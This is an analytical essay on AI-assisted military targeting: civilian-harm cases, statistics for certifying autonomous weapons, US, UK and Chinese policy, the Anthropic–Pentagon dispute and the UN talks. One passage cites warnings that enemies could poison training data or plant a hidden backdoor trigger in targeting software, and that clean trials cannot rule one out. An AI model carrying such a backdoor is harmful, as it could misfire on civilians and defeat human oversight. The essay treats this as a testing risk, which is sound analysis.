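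In August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone crew and analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver was an aid worker, and the missile strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law and blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes.

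*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) attributes both strikes to confirmation bias and argues that AI can magnify it. A crew that already suspects a driver will find a label reading "possible explosives" very convincing. But the two cases call for different tools. In Kunduz, a program without any AI would have raised an alarm within a second by comparing the coordinates with the no-strike list. In Kabul, the analysts had plenty of data and misread it. Software that fused more sensor feeds might only have given them more footage of a man loading containers into a car. A tool that listed innocent explanations for what they saw might have helped more.

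Crootof also cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. Better identification could improve this part of the human record, but not the other half, in which the attackers had presumably identified the target correctly and civilians died anyway.

### Why these cases do not yield a comparison

Comparing Minab with Kunduz doesn't show whether AI makes targeting worse, and neither does blaming Minab on people, because a list of disasters doesn't include the total number of attacks. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of targets in Iran at 13,000 after a month. If the school were the only wrongful engagement among them, the record would be extraordinarily good. Nobody outside the US military can say how many others there were, and the military may not know either.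 In northern Iraq, journalists found that a far higher share of strikes had killed civilians than the coalition had acknowledged.

The Iran figures also have no comparison group. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters reporting that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in the country. If the US military had used the software for a randomly chosen half of its strikes, it could have measured the difference the software made. Instead, it can only compare this war with earlier ones, which it fought against other enemies and under other rules.

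Shabibi tried to compare civilian harm in Somalia before and after the US military introduced Maven's software there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. This result counts against confident promises that AI will spare civilians. It can't show that the software caused harm, because the US government had also loosened its rules for strikes there that year, and the number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified.

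Even a full count could make software look better than it is if armies use it for the easier strikes. In this invented example, officers with software make 50% more mistakes than officers without it, on both planned and dynamic strikes.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Planned strikes | 27 wrongful in 9,000 (0.3%) | 2 wrongful in 1,000 (0.2%) |
| Dynamic strikes | 30 wrongful in 1,000 (3%) | 20 wrongful in 1,000 (2%) |
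| All strikes | 57 wrongful in 10,000 (0.57%) | 22 wrongful in 2,000 (1.1%) |

Across all strikes, the officers with software appear about twice as good, but only because most of their strikes are of the safer kind. A fair comparison needs separate counts for each kind of strike.

Avoided errors also go unreported. If an analyst takes a clinic off the target list because the software detected an ambulance bay, no one dies and journalists don't hear of it. The same is true if the software recommends the clinic and the analyst refuses. Armies could count both kinds of avoided error, since the systems presumably log what they recommend and what officers reject, but no army has published such figures.

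Secrecy affects even well-known cases. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike, and that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the usual review, and blamed the delay on failures going back years. Either way, units that were still bombing Iran could not learn from the interviews.

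### Rushed checks or weak ones

Some people who have studied these cases think the human checks failed because commanders rushed them. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told The Washington Post that checks have to keep pace as the pressure to find more targets grows. If this view is right, the remedy is more analysts and fewer targets a day.

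The officer with 20 seconds for each name and the commanders who bypassed warnings to save time are good evidence for this. In experimental work reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that people relied less blindly on an automated aid when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy. Conditions that an army controls can therefore change how well people check.

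Keating takes the more pessimistic view that these weapons remain dangerous even with a person in charge. The analysts in Kabul had eight hours. Officials had years, mostly in peacetime, to notice the school in Minab, and they repeatedly approved it as a target. People also pay less attention when mistakes are rare, and mistakes will become rarer as the machines improve. On this view, people given more time to approve a target would mostly still approve it.

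Time alone seems to help little. The officials who kept revalidating the school were apparently checking the entry against the same old information, while the analyst who doubted the entry had noticed changes at the site itself. The crew over Kunduz could see the hospital throughout but had left behind the list they needed. In each case somebody had evidence that could have exposed the mistake, but the person about to approve the attack either did not receive it or did not use it. An officer with two minutes and a recent photograph may catch more errors than one with an hour and the original file.

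The pessimists are therefore right about approval as many armies practise it, in which the officer sees the recommendation and a summary of the evidence behind it, but not about human checks in general. The bird experiment shows that people can improve on a machine's answers when they have knowledge the machine lacks, and the analyst in 2019 apparently knew something that wasn't in the database.

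Armed forces could measure how well their officers catch wrong recommendations. Airports already test their screeners this way, by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures and recording how many the screeners catch. In an exercise, a headquarters could mix recommendations it knows to be wrong with real ones, and give some officers 20 seconds for each, others two minutes and others 20 minutes. If one group caught 60 of 100 planted errors, its true rate would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent. If the rate rose steeply with time, that would show that rushing was the problem, whereas a low rate even at 20 minutes would support the pessimists. Half of the officers at each speed could also receive fresh evidence from a separate source, to see whether it helped more than the extra minutes did. The headquarters would also have to count the sound recommendations that officers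 rejected, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

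## How a machine could be certified as good enough

An army that wants a machine to decide without an officer's approval needs to know how often the machine is wrong. A trial with no mistakes shows only that the error rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the size of the trial.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the gun at the checkpoint would wrongly fire on a share *p* of civilian vehicles. Its chance of getting through *n* independent vehicles without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value left is about:

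3/*n*

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show that the gun wrongly fires on fewer than 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000. If the gun makes one mistake, they need about 4,700 trials in all, and if it makes two, they need about 6,300.

A good machine can easily fail such a test. A gun that wrongly fires on 1 vehicle in 10,000 is ten times better than required, but has a 74 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 vehicles without a mistake. Testers can reduce this problem by running longer trials that allow a few errors.

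Comparing the machine with people often takes more trials, because the human error rate is uncertain too. The table shows how many cases each side must judge to give testers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist.

| Error rates to tell apart | Cases for each side |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
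| 0.2% and 0.4% | About 11,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The third row matches the earlier example, in which the machine wrongly fires on 20 civilian vehicles in 10,000 and the soldiers on 40. The soldiers would need 390 hours to judge 11,700 vehicles at two minutes each. About 4,000 would be enough if the machine and the soldiers judged the same vehicles and the machine erred only on ones the soldiers also misjudged. If their mistakes were unrelated, using the same vehicles would barely reduce the number needed.

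### Why a clean record may not last

These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the war. If testers film 100 vehicles on each of 30 days, they have 3,000 vehicles but only 30 days' worth of light and weather. If errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.05, the formula used earlier for overlapping sources makes each day worth about 17 independent vehicles, and the whole trial about 500. If the program made no errors, testers could then conclude only that its error rate is below about 1 in 170, not 1 in 1,000. And if the program fails only in a haze that comes one day in a hundred, 30 days of trials would probably miss it.

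Enemies make this problem worse because they can choose the cases the machine faces. A pattern of paint that fools the machine might appear on one trial vehicle in 100,000, but an enemy who discovers it can put it on every vehicle. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, warns in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that enemies could also corrupt the training data or plant a back door, a hidden trigger that makes the software misbehave. Three thousand trials without an error can't rule out a trigger that none of them contained. Testers have to search for such weaknesses deliberately, and a search that finds nothing is much harder to turn into an error rate than trial results are.

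Software updates also undermine the evidence. If an army updated the gun every week and ran 3,000 new trials each time, it would need 156,000 trials a year. It could instead replay the same recordings of vehicles after every update, which takes little effort and catches many new faults. But developers would learn which recordings the software fails on and adjust it to pass them, so a clean result would gradually become less informative.

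### Legal reviews of new weapons

Most states have a legal duty to examine a weapon before they use it. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The article sets no maximum error rate and no required number of trials. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules.

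Reviewers of an autonomous weapon have to examine both its effects and how it chooses targets, so its error rate becomes part of the legal evidence. With a rifle, they can concentrate on the effects because a soldier will judge each target. Reviewers can't assess every future attack, so the commander who switches on an autonomous weapon still has to judge whether that use is lawful.

It is less clear whether Article 36 requires a review of decision-support software. A state might treat the software as an office tool and skip the review, although "means or method of warfare" could cover software that helps an army choose which buildings to bomb. An army that wants to fulfil the purpose of Article 36 should review it, since a wrong recommendation can lead to as many deaths as a faulty weapon.

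### The Pentagon's directive

The most detailed public rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon normally has to pass through these steps:

1. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design. They look at its limits on time and area, the risks to anyone who is not a target, the plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review.
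2. Engineers and military testers examine the hardware and software, including how the weapon behaves against an enemy who takes countermeasures.
3. Before troops receive the weapon, three senior officials check the test results, the training, the controls and a completed legal review. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.
4. If the software, mission, setting, targets or expected countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs both approvals again.

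This covers many of the ways trial results can mislead, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls on officials to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and assigns an under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A single limit for all weapons would make little sense, since a missile interceptor at sea and a gun beside a road endanger different people. But without a published threshold for each weapon, outsiders can't tell whether "acceptable" means one wrongful engagement in 100 or one in 100,000.

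The definition of an unintended engagement is also narrow. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, along with unacceptable harm to bystanders. If the target list mislabels a clinic as a barracks and the weapon hits the clinic as ordered, the weapon has arguably worked as intended. An error like the one at Minab might therefore not count against the weapon.

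The fourth step leaves room for argument about which updates are substantial. Smaller updates still need tests to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse, but those tests don't require a new estimate of the error rate. The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unwanted behaviour. Reprogramming is sensible when the weapon has a fault, but every change makes the earlier trials weaker evidence about the version now in use.

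One exemption from the senior reviews covers weapons that defend a manned base against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire only at equipment and an operator can stop them. The gun at the checkpoint might qualify if the sergeant watched it, although a truck with a driver inside may not count as equipment. The gun would not qualify if the officer switched it on at noon and left, because nobody would be there to stop it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

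Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. The Pentagon declines to discuss the reviews of individual weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The public therefore can't find out how strict the reviews are in practice.

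The directive does not require a human in the loop. It sets out how an autonomous weapon, which needs no person in the loop, can be approved. Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive. President Trump signed it on 5 June, so the 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, though it may have issued one privately.

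The memorandum gives some idea of what an update should contain, calling for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied conditions, including unintended ones. An error-free trial on the road where the gun will stand is evidence of reliability, but testing robustness requires trials on other roads, in other seasons and against enemy tricks. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, and a plan that should include a dedicated test range. These could matter more than the wording about human judgement if the methods specify sample sizes and fresh test cases.

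But the memorandum also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks. In his letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that enemies might trigger accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

Congress may define the standard itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon records the data and logic behind its choice of target. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban AI from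 deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, however well it performed in tests.

Near misses would be especially useful. If a gun wrongly marks a bus as a target but a soldier stops it in time, testers can learn as much about the software as they would from a fatal mistake. But the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In the summer the bill's passage was still uncertain, and the House version was less detailed.

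### Britain and China

In a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon live or by setting its limits beforehand. The officer who switches on the gun at noon could satisfy the policy if she set tight enough limits on it. Britain has also joined the 1977 protocol, so it has to review new weapons under Article 36.

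The British government said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. But it later rejected a House of Lords committee's advice to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, which makes the commitment difficult to check. The British and American wordings are both flexible, and neither specifies how many mistakes a tester should allow the gun to make. The Cove counts three different policy formulas among Australia's military partners, so a system that one ally has approved may not satisfy another.

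China has proposed a ban that would affect few weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. An off switch would then be enough to exempt a weapon from the ban, even if it often mistook farmers for soldiers. The paper classed other autonomous weapons as "acceptable", provided that people can control them.

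### Testing targeting software against the law

The directive mainly governs weapons, so software that only recommends targets can escape its reviews, which is one reason CSIS wants a broader definition. In *Testing the Limits*, Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey propose a stricter rule, under which states would have to prove before deployment that such systems can operate within the law of armed conflict. Independent auditors would examine the technical results and how people use the system, and states would publish enough information for public scrutiny.

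Shoker and Dorsey object to existing tests mainly because AI companies test models in isolation, in calm conditions, and largely for other risks. A model that answers legal questions well may still mislead an officer who has 20 seconds to decide and hundreds of targets left to check. They would therefore test the model together with its data, screen, operators, chain of command and working pace. This is the right combination to test because the officer can correct some of the machine's mistakes or add new ones.

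It also means that testing takes a lot of officers' time. If an officer spends five minutes on each case, 3,000 cases take 250 hours, and the trial needs many officers so that it doesn't just measure one officer's habits. Quicker tests of the model alone are still useful for rejecting bad models early. But the legal test by Li and colleagues had 136 scenarios, and a model with a perfect score on that many independent cases could still be wrong about once in 45.

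Armed forces have good reason to keep some results secret, since an enemy could use a list of the machine's failures to fool it. They could still publish the method, the number of cases and the overall error rates, and let auditors with security clearance check the rest. They have much less reason to conceal whether anyone ran such a test.

Shoker and Dorsey also give an example of a measurement that doesn't settle the legal question. The Pentagon reported that new tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, but this figure doesn't show whether staff found more of the civilians. The centre that helped to develop the tools shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, which leaves fewer specialists to check whether they did.

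### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A developer can also judge that its own model is unfit for a task. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. Claude was already helping with targeting in the Maven system, so Anthropic was not objecting to military work in general.

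The Pentagon answered that it needed the model for "any lawful use", as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts. In the Pentagon's view, existing law and policy already set the limits, and a supplier should not add its own. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 then required that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memo also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use, and places accountability within the military chain of command.

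Two federal courts have disagreed about the designation, though neither case was about whether Claude was accurate enough to choose targets. In August a court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

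Anthropic and the Pentagon each lack something a fair judge of the model would need. Anthropic knows a lot about how its models fail, but it doesn't see most military missions and isn't accountable to voters. The Pentagon knows the missions and answers to elected leaders, but it wants the capability quickly. A company's veto could leave soldiers without a tool in the middle of a battle. But a developer that discovered a back door in a deployed model could not withdraw the model until officials agreed, and NSPM-11 contains no procedure for handling the developer's warning.

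Whether a model is reliable enough depends on the task, and neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published trials that would settle the question for any kind of target. If the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to deploy the weapon, as Shoker and Dorsey propose, Anthropic did not have to show that its model would fail. But Shoker and Dorsey also criticise AI companies for concentrating on fully autonomous weapons, because this draws attention away from the targeting software the companies already help build.

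### What states agreed at the UN

An international treaty could set a common standard, but states have not agreed to negotiate one. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that states will decide only afterwards whether the text should be binding.

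The wording was weakened during the last night of the conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a draft at about two in the morning would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, so a few states could block the rest. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. It gives states two years to work on a text, but any of them can still block its adoption.

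In March the draft under discussion required "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which many states wanted to apply from a weapon's design to its use. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The Lieber Institute explains the American argument that how much judgement is needed varies with the weapon and the mission. A person may not have time to approve each shot in a defence against a swarm of drones, but usually does when a drone is searching for targets in a city.

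That argument justifies different requirements for different weapons, but it doesn't justify dropping the word "control". Testers can measure control, for example by recording how often an operator stops the gun within two seconds of seeing a child, but they can't test a weapon for its operator's good faith. The American wording describes how a person should behave, which may help a court after an attack but would be of little use to an official deciding whether to approve the machine.

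### A trial beside the soldiers

Article 36, the Pentagon's directive, the British policy and the wording under discussion at the UN do not require a comparison with human performance. A machine could pass all these reviews while making more mistakes than the soldiers it replaced, or fail them while making fewer. There are some good reasons not to require the comparison, since the law applies to each attack regardless of what others would have done, and some tasks, such as shooting down a missile, can't be done by hand, so there is no human performance to compare. But no official has to check whether a machine meets Kendall's condition that it do a better job than people.

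An army could check part of the machine's performance without letting it fire. It could install the gun's cameras and software at working checkpoints, record every decision the software would have made, and leave the real decisions to the soldiers. Whenever the software would have fired on a vehicle that then passed harmlessly, testers would count a wrongful engagement. At 30 civilian vehicles an hour, 11,700 would pass through one checkpoint in about 16 days. Testers should spread the trial over many checkpoints and several seasons, because 16 similar days would provide much weaker evidence.

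Missed targets are harder to measure this way. To show that the software misses fewer than 1 truck bomb in 20, testers would need to see it detect about 60 in a row. If one vehicle in 10,000 carried a bomb, they would have to watch about 600,000 vehicles, which would take more than two years at one checkpoint. So they would have to stage most of the attacks with actors, who may not behave like real bombers. A silent trial also can't show how drivers would react to the gun's own siren and warning shots.

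The machine's developer and the unit that wants it both have reason to want it to pass, so neither should choose the test cases or score the results. An independent test office could do both, using soldiers from other units as the human baseline. Its certificate should expire, and should name the software version, the kind of place and the types of target that the test covered.

The certificate also needs a rule for suspending the machine. Suppose a gun certified at 1 wrongful engagement per 1,000 civilian vehicles made four in its first 1,000. If the certified rate were right, the chance of at least that many errors would be only about 2 per cent. A sensible army would suspend the gun sooner, because each error could kill a family and the cause of the first might show that others would follow. According to CNAS, the US military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the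 2003 invasion of Iraq after it shot down a second friendly aircraft.

Suspending the machine is safe only if people can still do its job. The Senate's draft bill would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills that soldiers need to keep. If crews stopped practising, their error rate would rise, and the machine could outperform them in the next comparison without having improved.
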